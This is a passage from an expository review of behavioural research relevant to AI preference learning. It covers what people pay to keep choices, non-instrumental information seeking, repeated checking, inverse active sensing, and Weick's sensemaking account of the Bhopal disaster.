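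They recruited people online in 2021 and 2022. For 370 of the 1,792 who finished, they could not locate an indifference point, usually because the person always took the same lottery. The other 1,422 were willing to pay 67 points on average to choose for themselves, or 5.0% of the expected value of the lottery. The average hides a lot of disagreement:

| Group | Share of people | Average price within the group |
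|---|---|---|
| Would pay to choose | 53.8% | 14% of expected value |
| Would pay nothing either way | 19.1% | 0 |
| Would pay not to choose | 27.1% | 9% of expected value |

More than a quarter of the participants had a negative control value, meaning they gave up money so that a stranger would decide for them. The median was only 12 points, so a fairly small number of people who strongly wanted to choose account for much of the average.

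Three checks count against the possibility that people were not quite indifferent and paid to get the lottery they preferred. First, the average was slightly higher, at 5.6%, among the 49% who answered most consistently and so had the most precise indifference points. Second, Freundt and colleagues calculate that any remaining instrumental benefit for this group was worth less than 1% of the lottery. Third, the 743 people who kept the choice and had to make it were split almost exactly evenly between the two lotteries. An even split could also arise if half strongly preferred one lottery and half the other, but people offered a larger prize in lottery B were no more likely to take it, as one would expect if the prize had been set to make them indifferent.

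Ten points were worth less than a penny, so the average price was under seven pence, and people may be careless with such small sums. Freundt and colleagues so repeated the experiment in a laboratory with Swiss students and much higher stakes. The average was 43 points: 45.5% would pay to choose, 22.8% would pay not to, and the rest would pay nothing either way. The difference from the online average could be due to chance. In money, though, the students gave up considerably more, which fits Bartling and colleagues' finding that people value control more when the stakes are higher.

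### Handing the choice to a coin

In another version, people could leave the choice between the lotteries to a coin toss instead of a stranger. The average price fell by half, to 33 points. Of the 195 participants, 46.7% would still pay to choose and 31.3% would pay for the coin to decide. Among the 97 most consistent participants, the average was 15 points, which could have been due to chance.

Perhaps half of what people pay in the main experiment is to avoid having another person decide for them. If so, a single control value for each person is too simple, because the value depends on who or what would decide instead. Whether people treat an AI system more like the stranger or more like the coin would need to be tested separately.

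The coin also suggests another explanation, that people like or dislike randomness itself. Economists have found that some people will pay to let chance decide between two options they like about equally. Such a person treats the stranger as another randomising device, and her negative price reflects a taste for randomness. Someone with the opposite taste would pay to know which lottery she will get. Freundt and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data how much of the behaviour comes from each motive. But they point out that a dislike of randomness alone does not easily explain why people paid twice as much to avoid the stranger as to avoid the coin.

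The distinction matters in practice because telling a woman in advance which lottery she will get might be enough if she dislikes randomness, but would do nothing for her if she wants to decide.

A subtler limit is that these prices come from people whom an experimenter has just asked whether they want to choose. Someone who pays to choose when asked might have been happier if another person had picked a lottery for them without ever offering the choice. Freundt and colleagues acknowledge this, but their method cannot measure it because it requires offering people the choice.

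### What questionnaires miss

Asking people how much they like to be in control may not tell a learner how much they would pay to keep a choice. Freundt and colleagues gave 791 of their participants four standard questionnaires, which covered whether they feel that events depend on them, how autonomously they act, how confident they are in their own abilities and how much they desire control, along with a standard survey question about freedom of choice. None of the five measures had a statistically significant relationship with what participants paid.

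Most of these measures capture felt control, or how much control people think they have, and there is no particular reason why that should predict what they would pay for more. The result for the desire-for-control questionnaire is more surprising. Its correlation with payment was 0.06, and the margin of error extends to little more than 0.12. Paid and self-reported measures of the same attitude often agree poorly, and ten noisy decisions about pennies will weaken any measured correlation. Another possibility is that people who say they want control mostly have in mind decisions where it gets them better results, a benefit the lottery task removes.

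Other traits were only slightly better predictors of how much people paid. Men paid somewhat more than women, and people who said they were willing to take risks paid more than cautious people. Trust in others made no difference. This is reassuring about the method, because if people had paid out of fear that the stranger would choose badly, less trusting people should have paid more.

### Does choosing make people expect better luck?

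People might also pay to choose because they think that picking a lottery makes it more likely to win, which psychologists call the illusion of control. The two-step method does not rule this out. If a participant thinks lottery B is lucky, her early choices will show it, and the program will lower B's prize until she is indifferent. But if she thinks that choosing any lottery herself improves its odds, the belief favours A and B equally while she is choosing between them, so the program can't detect it. It appears only later, as a willingness to pay to choose, and her measured control value would then reflect a false belief about the odds.

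The classic evidence comes from a lottery that Ellen Langer ran in 1975. *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024) recounts that people who had picked their own ticket wanted $8.67 on average to give it up, while people given one at random wanted $1.96, even though all the tickets had the same chance of winning. Textbooks have repeated the result for decades as proof that choosing makes people feel luckier.

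Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, offer two more ordinary explanations, neither of which requires people to think that the ticket they chose had better odds. The tickets in Langer's studies carried different football players, letters or symbols, so people who chose may have liked theirs better. They may also have feared the regret of selling a ticket they had picked and then seeing it win.

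Even when choosers do report better odds, choosing may not be the cause. Suppose one person in five believes the middle ticket of three has a 50% chance of winning, and everyone else correctly believes each ticket has a one-in-three chance. If they can choose, the believers in the middle ticket take it and report 50%. If the experimenter hands out tickets at random, only a third of these believers get the middle ticket, and the whole group of believers reports 33% on average. The choosers' overall average will be about three points higher, even though choosing changed nobody's beliefs.

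Klusowski and colleagues ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people. In the first seven, some people chose their lottery numbers or colours and others received them at random. Choosers did not feel more likely to win, and they did not bet more. In one experiment, both groups bet 21 cents of a 50-cent bonus on average. The researchers also checked that bets would respond to a real advantage. Choosers bet 25 cents and non-choosers 20 when some numbers were openly better than others, but both groups bet 18 cents when all the numbers had the same chance of winning.

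A small difference did appear when people stated a probability. With three identical boxes, one of which held a dollar, choosers gave their own box a 35.6% chance and non-choosers 32.1%, about the same gap as in the invented example. Between 76% and 85% of people in these experiments gave their own box exactly the odds that chance implies, so the whole effect came from the minority who didn't.

To find out whether choosing had created those beliefs, Klusowski and colleagues looked at the highest probability each person gave to any box. If choosing makes a box seem luckier, this number should be higher among people who have chosen, but it was not. In their last experiment, as Monson and colleagues report, 24% of people gave the boxes unequal odds before anyone had selected a box, compared with 19% of those who had chosen one and 36% of those who had received one at random.

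Monson and colleagues repeated that experiment with 3,064 people and stricter checks on attention. The share who gave unequal odds was 20.7% before selection, 22.0% after choosing and 22.2% after a random assignment. They used a statistical method that can measure support for no effect, and found substantial support. People who scored higher on a scale of gambling problems, or who agreed, for example, that horoscopes are right too often for coincidence, were more likely to give unequal odds. So false beliefs about luck are fairly common, but people seem to have held these beliefs before the experiment rather than acquired them by choosing.

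This evidence is about one-off choices between identical options. Langer also thought that competition, familiarity and active involvement could produce an illusion of control, and the box experiments did not test those. The business game provides some evidence on involvement. Bartling and colleagues let principals pay to roll the dice that settled their winnings. If principals thought their own throw was luckier, they should have been willing to pay, but 91% would pay nothing. Together, these results make a false belief in better odds a poor general explanation for paying to choose, though it could still be the right one for a particular gambler.

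Klusowski and colleagues also tested whether people enjoy something more because they chose it. In the laboratory, some people picked one of four identical-looking chocolates and others got one at random. The two groups expected to like their chocolates about equally (6.0 for choosers and 5.9 for the others on a nine-point scale) and afterwards reported liking them about equally (7.1 and 7.0). With pictures of labelled chocolates, where choosing could get people a flavour they liked, expected satisfaction was 7.8 with a choice and 6.0 without.

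### The size, sign and spread of control value

A learner needs some starting assumption about control value before it knows much about a person. The experiments give quite different averages, partly because they measure different things:

| Experiment | People | Average price of keeping the choice | What else the price may include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues | 50 | £2.50 on a choice worth £5 | Hunches about particular shapes, doubts about the adviser |
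| Munuera and colleagues | 36 | 17% of the reward | Dislike of following an instruction on the screen |
| Bartling and colleagues | 69 | 16.7% of the lottery's value | Authority over a project that affects someone else |
| Freundt and colleagues | 1,422 | 5.0% of the lottery's value | Dislike of randomness |

The best available starting point for the value of choosing itself is 5% of what is at stake, a figure that comes from by far the largest sample and the cleanest method. The larger figures are still useful for predicting behaviour, because people outside the laboratory also have hunches and doubts about advisers. But a learner that used 17% or 50% would overestimate how much people value choosing itself, because some of them are only trying to get a better result. The invented driver, whose control value is 15% of what the better route is worth, is typical of people who would pay to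 choose rather than of people in general.

It also makes sense to let the value of control grow with the stakes. Doubling the payoffs in the business game roughly doubled it. Munuera and colleagues found that a bonus added to rewards won through free choice explained behaviour better than a constant bias towards free choice. But all these experiments used amounts from pennies to a few tens of dollars, so they don't establish that people would give up 5% of the value of a house to pick it themselves.

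The learner's starting assumption must allow for negative values. If it rules them out, the learner will misread about a quarter of people, and will probably treat their willingness to pay to have someone else choose as error. Values also vary widely between people. Freundt and colleagues' figures imply a standard deviation of about 14% of expected value, nearly three times the mean. Each estimate rests on ten decisions, so some of that spread is measurement error, and people's true values must be somewhat closer together.

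Because people vary so much, it is valuable to know whether a particular person wants to choose. Suppose an assistant handles many choices between equally good options and the lottery percentages carry over. Compared with choosing for everyone, letting everyone choose would be worth an average of 5% of the stakes per decision. Letting only the people who want to choose do so would be worth a little over 7%.

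Individual differences seem fairly stable within one kind of task. Principals who paid more for control in one round of the business game tended to pay more in others. The people who took part in two of Munuera and colleagues' experiments showed similar preferences in both, with a correlation of 0.54. It is much less clear that someone who pays to choose a lottery will also pay to choose a road or a restaurant, and Freundt and colleagues warn that the preference may depend heavily on the setting. Since questionnaires are little help, the learner has to base its estimate on decisions of the relevant kind in which the person gives something up to keep the choice. Ordinary records of behaviour rarely show what the person gave up.

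## Acting to reduce uncertainty when the answer changes nothing

A man who keeps walking back from his car to try his front door spends time partly to protect his house and partly to relieve his doubt. To tell how much of a check is for protection and how much is for relief, a learner first has to work out how much the check helps him decide what to do.

### What information is worth

The value of information is the gain in expected outcome from deciding after learning something rather than before. To calculate it, take each thing the person might learn, find the best action in that case, and average the expected outcomes. Then subtract what she could expect without learning anything:

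value of information = (average of the best expected outcomes after learning) − (best expected outcome without learning)

Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016), in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, give the example of a clairvoyant who charges $100 to reveal whether share prices will rise or fall. Suppose that both are equally likely, and that an investor who buys will gain or lose $300. Without the clairvoyant, she makes nothing on average. With his help, she buys only before a rise, which earns her $300 half the time, or $150 on average. The information is worth $150, so she should pay. But if she already owns the shares and can't sell them, she will gain or lose the $300 whatever he tells her, so the information is worth nothing.

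News has no value for a decision when one action is best whatever the news turns out to be. The value of news is the expected outcome of choosing after hearing it minus the expected outcome of choosing before. Here the person chooses the same action either way, and its expected outcome averaged over all the possible news equals its expected outcome before the news, so the difference is zero. The value can't be negative, because the person can always ignore what she hears. Someone who cares only about outcomes would therefore never pay for news she can't use, and would have no reason to refuse free news.

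### Three checks of one door

Suppose the man leaves his door unlocked on 2% of the days he goes out, and a break-in would cost him 500. For simplicity, assume an unlocked door always leads to a break-in. A check takes time and trouble that he values at 1, and it catches and fixes an unlocked door 90% of the time. The first check is worth 0.02 × 0.9 × 500 = 9, so he should clearly make it.

If he finds nothing wrong, either the door is locked or he missed that it is unlocked. Before the check, these outcomes had probabilities of 98% and 0.2%, so by Bayes' rule the chance that the door is unlocked is now 0.002 / 0.982, or about 0.204%. A second check is worth 0.92, slightly less than it costs. After two checks that find nothing, the chance is about 0.02%, and a third check is worth 0.09.

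A learner that considers only outcomes, and assumes that the man knows these probabilities, can explain a third check only by raising its estimate of what a break-in would cost him. The third check is worth making only if that loss exceeds about 5,400, so the learner overestimates how much he dreads burglary by more than a factor of ten. An alarm that lowered his yearly chance of a burglary by one percentage point would be worth 5 a year to him, but an assistant relying on this estimate would spend up to 54 a year on it. Each further check multiplies the estimate by about ten, so a man who checks his door ten times would appear to fear a loss of 54 billion.

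A learner with the Boltzmann model can dismiss a single third check as a slip. With β at 2, it gives such a check a probability of 14%. Ten mornings in a row would have a probability of about three in a billion, so the learner would soon have to lower β or raise the loss. But several other changes to the example would also make him check exactly three times:

| What differs | In the example | A value that leads to three checks |
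|---|---|---|
| Cost of a break-in to him | 500 | 6,000 |
| How often he thinks he leaves the door unlocked | 2% of days | 20% of days |
| How often he thinks a check catches an unlocked door | 90% | 50% |
| Cost of a check to him | 1 | 0.05 |
| Comfort he gets from each check, whatever its effect on the door | 0 | 0.95 |

Only the change in the first row is about burglary. The next two are changes in belief, the fourth is about walking back to the door, and the last is a non-instrumental value. The learner can't work out which of these is true from the number of checks, so it needs evidence about why people look for information.

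### Paying for news that nobody can use

Bennett and colleagues ran a lottery that paid 20 cents or nothing with equal probability. While people waited for the result, they watched five cards turn over, one every three seconds, and could choose which of two sets to watch. In one set, a majority of black cards meant a win and a majority of red cards a loss. In the other, the colours were unrelated to the result. The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which people paid only if they won. Everyone saw the result at the end, so choosing the informative cards only let people learn it a few seconds earlier.

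Averaged over the four prices, 40 participants chose the informative cards on 44% of trials and gave up 2.9% of their available winnings. In a second group of 40, the figures were 43% and 2.8%. A model of people who cared only about money predicted too few informative choices for every participant in the first group. A model that added a dislike of remaining uncertain fitted 37 of the 40 better, even after a penalty for its extra parameter. These modeling results are stronger evidence than occasional paid choices alone, because a careless person will sometimes pick the costlier option by mistake.

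People will also accept pain for information that doesn't change their outcome. In *When knowledge hurts*, Bode, Sun and colleagues (2023) showed 40 people a coin with a different prize on each side, without saying which colour carried which prize. To find out, participants had to let a device heat their forearm to a level they had earlier rated as low, moderate or high pain. Those who refused saw which colour won but never learned how much they had won on that toss. The prize was added to their total either way. Participants accepted even high pain, at an average of 45.8°C, on nearly half of the trials.

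In these two experiments, people knew the odds and the price. *The effect of noninstrumental information on reward learning* reports a similar preference when people had to learn the odds from experience. They chose a worse-paying option more often when it let them learn the result early. A preference learner usually has data more like this, and it could easily infer that people liked the worse option for its payoff.

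Animals do this too, and sometimes give up much more to do it. *Do goldfish like to be informed?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which starlings had to wait ten seconds after each choice for any food to arrive. They preferred an option that gave food 5% of the time to one that gave it 50% of the time when only the 5% option immediately signalled whether food was coming.

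### Why people want to know

A dislike of uncertainty is the simplest explanation, and Bennett and colleagues built it into their better model. But they compared that model mainly with one in which information had no value of its own, so their result shows that people valued the news but is weaker evidence about why. In the second experiment, people chose the informative set more often when the cards turned over faster. We would expect this if people dislike time spent in doubt, but the effect was small.

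People may instead enjoy looking forward to a win. Early news gives winners longer to savour the win and losers longer to be disappointed, so this explanation requires the pleasure to outweigh the disappointment. Bode and colleagues' results suggest that anticipation plays some part. Their participants accepted pain more often when the average prize was higher, even if the gap between the two prizes stayed the same. A higher average gives people more to look forward to without making them less certain about the result. A wider gap also made participants more willing to accept pain, which fits a dislike of uncertainty as well.

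Simple conditioning could produce the same behaviour without any thought about uncertainty. An animal that often sees a green light before food may come to like the light, and if it dislikes the signal for no food less than it likes the green light, it will prefer the option with signals. Ajuwon and colleagues tested this with eight goldfish, which learn by conditioning much as birds do. Over 30 days, each fish had more than 500 choices between an option with informative signals and one without. The fish learned which colours predicted food but showed no preference for the informative option. This counts against conditioning as a full explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because the study used only eight fish, one kind of tank and a five-second wait.

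People can also be curious about results that no longer matter. In *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking*, 38 people pumped up balloons for money. After a trial, they could spend time to find out how far the balloon could have gone. They did so in 52% of trials where they had banked their winnings and 40% of trials where the balloon had burst. Some may have hoped to learn about the next balloon.

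It is hard to rule out that people seek information because they believe it might be useful, since outside the laboratory it often is. Bennett and colleagues told their participants that the results were already fixed. If people had been testing whether the cards helped, their preference might have faded over the seven rounds, but it did not. People may, however, seek information out of a general tendency that serves them well elsewhere, without believing that it will help in this case. In active inference, information gain is part of what an agent pursues in every choice, through a quantity called expected free energy.

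Some people would rather not learn an outcome in advance. *Uncertainty and Denial* describes a survey that asked people to imagine they would gain or lose $1,000 at the end of an hour, and whether they would want to learn which at the start. Finding out cost between nothing and $2,000. Refusing the information when it was free saved no money, and the researchers interpret this refusal as a choice to "live in denial". When the information had a price, people wanted it most if the event was neither very likely nor very unlikely, though this effect was small.

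Refusing free news is weaker evidence of wanting to avoid it than paying to avoid it, since a person who doesn't care either way might also refuse. The survey's choices were also hypothetical. To measure how much ignorance is worth to someone, an experimenter would have to charge her for staying ignorant. Still, a learner should allow the value of information to be negative for some people, as it should with the value of control. Otherwise it will treat a patient who leaves a test result unopened as careless about her health.

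### Doubt under threat

News about a lottery is usually pleasant or harmless, but checking a door concerns a possible loss, and doubt may feel worse when something bad could happen. In *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans*, de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) showed 45 people one of two rocks on each of 320 trials and asked them to predict whether a snake was under it. Every snake came with a painful electric shock to the hand. The chance of a snake under each rock changed every 26 to 38 trials, so people had to keep learning it.

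The researchers estimated each person's beliefs from her predictions and compared them with how stressed she said she felt. The best predictor of stress was the uncertainty that remains even when a person knows the odds. If p is the probability of a shock, this uncertainty is p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 at even odds and 0.09 when a shock is 90% likely. People therefore tended to feel more stressed when a shock was about as likely as not than when they were nearly sure of one, after allowing for how many shocks they had just received. Their pupil size and sweating followed the same pattern.

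Doubt is not always worse than bad news. In *Sensitivity towards Fear of Electric Shock in Passive Threat Situations*, people looked at cards that showed how likely a shock was, and their skin response rose steadily with the probability. The tasks may explain why this differs from what de Berker and colleagues found. Their participants had to make a prediction on every trial, which was hardest at even odds, so some of their stress may have come from having to answer. People in the other experiment could only wait. The source of the stress matters to a learner because someone who fears the shock itself will want to prevent it, while someone troubled mainly by doubt may feel better once she knows it is coming.

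### What repeated checking does to confidence

*OCD-like checking in the lab* (van den Hout, van Dis and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2003 experiment in which checking left people less certain. Healthy volunteers used a computer mouse to turn three of six virtual gas rings on and off and then check them. They reported which rings they had checked and how much they trusted their memory. Half then repeated the procedure with gas rings, and the other half with light bulbs. After the twentieth round, everyone was tested on gas rings again.

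Both groups still remembered accurately, but those who had kept checking gas rings trusted their memory much less and described it as less vivid and detailed. The researchers argue that repetition turns checking into a routine, so people pay less attention to what they see and have less to remember.

van den Hout and colleagues combined 28 experiments of this kind, with more than 1,600 people. Repeated checking lowered confidence by 0.89 standard deviations, a large effect. It also lowered accuracy, by 0.34 standard deviations, although most of the individual studies had been too small to detect this. *The Paradoxical Effect of Repeated Body Checking on Subjective Uncertainty* extends the idea to people who repeatedly check parts of their own bodies. About 95% of its participants correctly recalled the last part they had checked, and repetition made no significant difference to that.

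Doubt also leads to more checking. *Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry* describes an experiment that undermined people's confidence in their memory, after which they felt more doubt and stronger urges to check. So a person could check because he is unsure, become less sure as a result, and check again.

This could explain the man's third check without any unusual fear of burglars. If his memory of the first two checks is so vague that he gives it no weight, he still acts as if there is a 2% chance that the door is unlocked. The third and fourth checks then each seem worth 9 to him, as the first did. A partial loss of trust would also be enough. In the table, he checks three times if he thinks that each check catches an unlocked door half the time.

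Looking again may not improve the decision. Baptista, Maheu and colleagues (2021), in *Joint contributions of metacognition and self-beliefs to uncertainty-guided checking behavior*, asked 28 people to judge whether a cloud of moving dots was drifting left or right, and let them replay it as often as they liked. People replayed the harder displays more. But on equally hard displays, they were less accurate after a replay than when they answered at once. Since they chose when to replay, they may have done so when their attention had slipped. Each replay also put the dots in new positions, which could have confused them.

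People can keep checking after the reason for it has gone. In *Free operant observing in humans* (Morein-Zamir, Shahper and colleagues, 2018), 79 people were given two keys, only one of which earned 50-pence rewards at any moment. For 5 pence, they could press a third key that showed for a second and a half which one was working. The median participant pressed it about 4 times a minute, but nearly 10 times in a group that could also lose 50 pence by pressing the wrong key. These checks were useful, and people who checked more lost money less often.

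In a later session, nobody could lose money that way. The people who had faced losses still checked about 8 times a minute on average, compared with about 4 for those who never had. Their reported anxiety fell during that session, which suggests they checked more from habit than from continuing fear, but they may also have expected the losses to return. A learner given only data from the later session would overestimate how much these people cared about finding the right key.

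About 80% of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) check repeatedly. In a task run by Morein-Zamir and colleagues, patients checked more than other participants, and the possibility of losses changed their behaviour unusually little. *Why check?*, a meta-analysis of checking in OCD, states that researchers don't fully understand what besides uncertainty prompts it.

### Learning whether more effort buys more control

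The man may also keep checking because he thinks more effort brings more safety, which is sometimes true. Solomyak, Emanuel and Eldar (2026), in *The resource elasticity of control*, call control elastic when it depends on how much effort, time or money a person puts in. A cyclist can shorten her journey by pedalling harder. A bus passenger can choose a faster route, but once she has paid the fare, spending more won't get her there sooner. Both have some control over when they arrive, but only the cyclist's control is elastic.

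To find out how people learn the difference, Solomyak and colleagues had 514 people hunt for treasure on a series of imaginary planets. The treasure was worth 150 coins. Players could walk for free, which led them to the treasure 20% of the time, or buy tickets to try to board a vehicle that went there. One ticket cost 40 coins, two cost 60 and three cost 80, and each extra ticket gave them another chance to board. On some planets one ticket was usually enough, on others players needed all three, and on the rest tickets rarely helped. Players had to work out which kind of planet they were on from where they ended up.

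Players could learn this by keeping a separate record for each number of tickets. Most seemed to do something cleverer, which the researchers model as estimating how much control is available at best and whether getting it takes extra tickets. In this model, a success with one ticket suggests that control is available without extra tickets, while a failure with one suggests only that more might be needed. A failure with three suggests that control is low however many tickets one uses. A success with three doesn't show whether one would have been enough.

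The two accounts predict different behaviour on planets where tickets rarely helped. If players kept separate records for each number of tickets, they would learn nothing about one or two tickets from failing with three, and should have bought tickets on 63% of trips. The model with elasticity predicted 49%, and players bought them on 47%. However, players who failed with three tickets and decided to try again tended to buy three once more. Solomyak and colleagues suggest that they were spending as much as they could to find out whether control was possible at all.

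Some players started out strongly expecting extra tickets to help, and they bought more of them on planets where one ticket was enough. Suppose two extra tickets raise the chance of boarding by five percentage points. Since walking also leads to the treasure 20% of the time, the extra tickets raise the chance of reaching it by only four points. They cost 40 coins, so a learner that assumes the player knows these odds will infer that the treasure is worth at least 1,000 coins to her, more than six times its true value. This is the same mistake as in the door example, but here it comes from the player's belief about effort.

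Participants who overestimated elasticity tended to have a weaker sense of agency and more obsessive-compulsive symptoms, though none of the participants had a psychiatric diagnosis. The overall correlation between participants' biases and their symptoms was 0.33. Solomyak and colleagues can't tell which came first. People who waste effort may come to feel that their actions achieve little, or people who already feel that way may try harder to make up for it.

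Having control is easy to confuse with getting more reward because the two usually rise together. Li, Vriens and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Motivation to exert effort dynamically adapts to reward context and environmental controllability*. In their task, 61 students chose whether to attempt harder sums for more points. A correct answer to these sums won the points 80% of the time in some blocks and only 20% in others. Bonus points that did not depend on performance kept the average reward about the same. The students' motivation responded both to how much control they had and to how generous the task was. A learner that sees someone stop trying should therefore consider that the person may still want the reward but no longer expect effort to earn it.

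### Reading preferences from when people stop looking

Inverse active sensing infers a person's preferences from which information she gathers and when she stops. In *Inverse Active Sensing*, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2020) consider someone who runs a series of tests before committing to a decision, such as a doctor making a diagnosis. Her loss is a weighted sum of a penalty for a wrong decision, a penalty for missing a deadline, and the cost of the tests. The weights reflect how much she cares about each, and they can differ between diseases and between tests.

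After each result, the simulated doctor updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. She compares the expected losses from deciding now and from running the best available test before continuing. She usually chooses the option with the lower expected loss, with errors that follow the Boltzmann formula. The learner looks for the weights that make her tests and stopping points most probable. The method recovered weights close to the true ones from 300 simulated episodes by a decision-maker who cared three times as much about one kind of error as about the other. It also detected a simulated hospital's hidden preference for one of two tests.

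In the door example, the man's decision is to leave, and the error is to leave with the door unlocked. His third check shows only that the weight on a break-in must be at least 5,400 times the weight on a check. The method can reach that ratio by making him more afraid of burglary or less averse to checking. Jarrett and van der Schaar demonstrate the second possibility with a simulated doctor, who starts to double-check results when they lower her sensitivity to the cost of tests.

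Their loss has no term for reassurance, but the cost of a check could include it. The man would behave the same way if a check cost him 1 and comforted him by 0.95 as he would if it cost him 0.05 and gave no comfort. If the designer fixes the cost of a break-in at 500 and lets the cost of checking vary, the method will estimate a very low cost, as if he hardly minded checking. This is wrong about why he checks but fairly harmless, because an assistant would let him keep checking and not buy an alarm. If the designer fixes the cost of a check and lets the fear of burglary vary, the method will make the same mistake as the outcome-only learner.

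Jarrett and van der Schaar also allow for people who try to gain as much information as possible, whatever its use. This motive does little to explain the third check. By the measure that predicted stress, p × (1 − p), the man's uncertainty falls about 99% if he reasons correctly, from 0.0196 before the first check to 0.0002 before the third. A dislike of doubt strong enough to justify the third check would make the relief from the first worth about 87, nearly ten times what that check is worth as protection. Also, when p is small, p × (1 − p) is almost equal to p, so a strong dislike of doubt predicts nearly the same checks as a greater fear of burglary.

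The more serious difficulty is that the method assumes the man updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule. Under that assumption, each check must leave him surer that the door is locked, but the gas-ring experiments suggest that he may trust his memory less each time. To interpret the third check correctly, the method would have to estimate his beliefs as well as his weights, and his checks alone don't contain enough information for both. Jarrett and van der Schaar say that they describe what a person's behaviour effectively prioritises and make no claim about how the person thinks. In that sense, the man does act as if a break-in would cost him more than 5,400, but an assistant would be wrong to use that figure to decide how much to spend on an alarm.

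## Sensemaking and acting to keep the world orderly

The man at his front door knows exactly what he is unsure about, but people often have to act before they can say what their question is. The organizational psychologist Karl Weick built a theory of such situations, and two later theories deal with related ones. Each conflicts with an assumption of preference learning: that a person's wish exists before she acts on it, that it stays the same, or that it is about outcomes.

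### Acting first and understanding afterwards

Weick (1988), in *Enacted Sensemaking in Crisis Situations*, argues that people discover what they are dealing with by acting and then looking back at what happened. He sums this up by asking, "How can I know what I think until I see what I say?" A person talks, hears what she said, and infers from it what she thinks. Her conclusion influences what she says next and what she notices in it.

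Enactment is Weick's term for the way people's actions create part of the situation they then interpret. People pick out part of what is going on, guided by what they already expect. They then act on it, often pushing it towards their expectations. Their actions therefore tend to confirm what they believed, even if they had little reason to believe it at the start.

Suppose a chemical plant operator sees an unexpected temperature rise on a gauge. She might tap the gauge, call her supervisor, carry on with her tea break or walk out to look at the tank. Weick does not count this first response as enactment, because she is only reacting to a reading. But whatever she does affects what she sees next. If she carries on with her tea break, the tank has longer to heat up before the next reading, so she has partly caused the problem she then faces. After several rounds of reading and responding,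 her actions may have caused much of the problem.

People form a map from such episodes of which actions lead to which results, and use it to predict what will happen next time. The map has to be plausible but need not be accurate. Weick held in his later work that people generally favour plausibility over accuracy because they need an account they can act on while events are still moving.

Acting can also turn felt control into actual control. Weick reasons that people who think they can influence a crisis feel less stress, so they notice more of what is in front of them and are more likely to spot something they can do. A learner therefore shouldn't assume that an act that seems to serve only a feeling of control has no instrumental value.

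### What happened at Bhopal

In December 1984, a leak of methyl isocyanate gas from Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Weick starts his account well before the leak, with top managers who considered the plant unimportant and gave it little money for maintenance. Skilled workers grew discouraged and left, and procedures became sloppy, so the plant came to deserve the managers' low opinion. The company also cut the operating staff from 12 to 6 people per shift, which left fewer people to notice problems.

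Managers at Bhopal had announced that they had corrected every safety violation listed in a 1982 report. Weick thinks that when people do something public, voluntary and hard to reverse, they look for a strong justification, which can become an assumption that nobody questions. He argues that the managers came to take safety for granted in this way. They later disconnected the refrigeration that kept the chemical cool, and justified this as a fairly safe way to save electricity and recover the coolant.

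Then someone cleaning a pipe failed to insert a slip blind, a plate that seals the pipe off. Water backed up into a tank of methyl isocyanate and started a chemical reaction. Without refrigeration the tank heated up until its safety valves ruptured and the gas escaped.

Anyone walking around the plant beforehand would have noticed warning signs: rumbling in the tank, drops of water near it and stinging eyes. The plant relied on stinging eyes to detect leaks, but the people in charge paid them little attention. Holt recounts in *Sensemaking revisited* that decision makers kept thinking of the plant as "a factory that's stopped", although this did not match what the workers were experiencing. This description was plausible and made an emergency seem unlikely.

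According to the operating manual, workers were supposed to move leaking gas to a spare tank. In other cases, the situation would determine the right action. Weick thinks this is usually backwards, because people often don't know the right action until they have tried something. When the shift superintendent arrived, he asked what to do; he came from the administrative side of the plant. The company had a long-standing policy of secrecy, partly to avoid unnecessary alarm. Staff did not sound the siren until gas was reaching the open air, turned it off after five minutes, and restarted it only after gas had been escaping for 90 minutes.

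A learner that watched only these actions would infer that the managers cared little about safety. It might be right, since a former project engineer said that they had put saving money first. Weick thinks they also falsely believed the plant was safe, partly because of their own public statements. We can't tell from this case how much each factor contributed. Weick worked from newspaper reports and other people's studies, and he already knew the outcome. He also grants that crises have many causes and that sensemaking may play only a small part.

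### Wishes that follow the act

Weick writes mainly about understanding rather than wanting. But he argues that people often find their reasons for an action after taking it, and a wish is one kind of reason. The experiments with swapped faces also suggest this, since participants explained choices they had never made.

Suppose the woman who had builders in her kitchen has no preference between two radio stations when they leave. Each morning with a station adds 0.1 to its value for her, because she gets to know its presenters and starts to think of herself as one of its listeners. By chance, she hears one station on 15 of the first 20 mornings and the other on 5. The first is now worth one point more to her than the second, and with β at 2 she will choose it 88% of the time.

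A learner that infers she now prefers this station is correct. But the preference doesn't explain the first 20 mornings, and if the station closed, she wouldn't permanently lose a point of enjoyment each morning, because ten mornings with the other station would close the gap. An assistant that always plays whichever station is ahead widens the gap and so helps create the preference it is trying to satisfy.

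### A drive to make sense of things

Chater and Loewenstein (2016), in *The under-appreciated drive for sense-making*, propose that people have a drive to make sense of their experience, their lives and the world, and that economists have overlooked it. The mind does much of its interpreting automatically, by looking for simple descriptions. The drive also motivates people to seek out and think about information that helps with this. Wojtowicz, Chater and Loewenstein, in *The motivational processes of sense making*, argue that the drive benefits people because nobody can foresee all the uses of a piece of knowledge, and people who sought only knowledge with an obvious use would learn too little. The drive corrects for this, much as a subsidy encourages research. It could therefore help explain why people pay to see cards that predict a lottery result they can't change.

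The theory accounts for more than a dislike of uncertainty would. According to Warwick Business School, where Chater works, it applies to curiosity, boredom, hostility to challenging points of view, and the appeal of religion and conspiracy theories. Boredom, for example, is hard to explain by a dislike of uncertainty alone, because a dull afternoon leaves little in doubt. The theory can explain it as wanting to make sense of things and having nothing to work on.

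In Chater and Loewenstein's model, people can trade this drive off against their other goals, so a learner could add a term for it to the reward function, as it could for control value. However, it is hard to say what the term should measure. A measure of simplicity would favour routine, because "breakfast at seven every day" is a shorter description than a list of different times. But the theory is mainly about how people handle information, and the claim that they rearrange their lives to make them simpler to describe goes a step beyond that. The woman might also find a perfectly predictable kitchen boring.

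### Choosing by stories

People often have to choose when nobody can list the possible outcomes or say how probable they are. In *Conviction Narrative Theory*, Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett (2023) call this radical uncertainty. They argue that people then rely on narratives, meaning mental accounts of what causes what, what a situation resembles, and who means well or ill.

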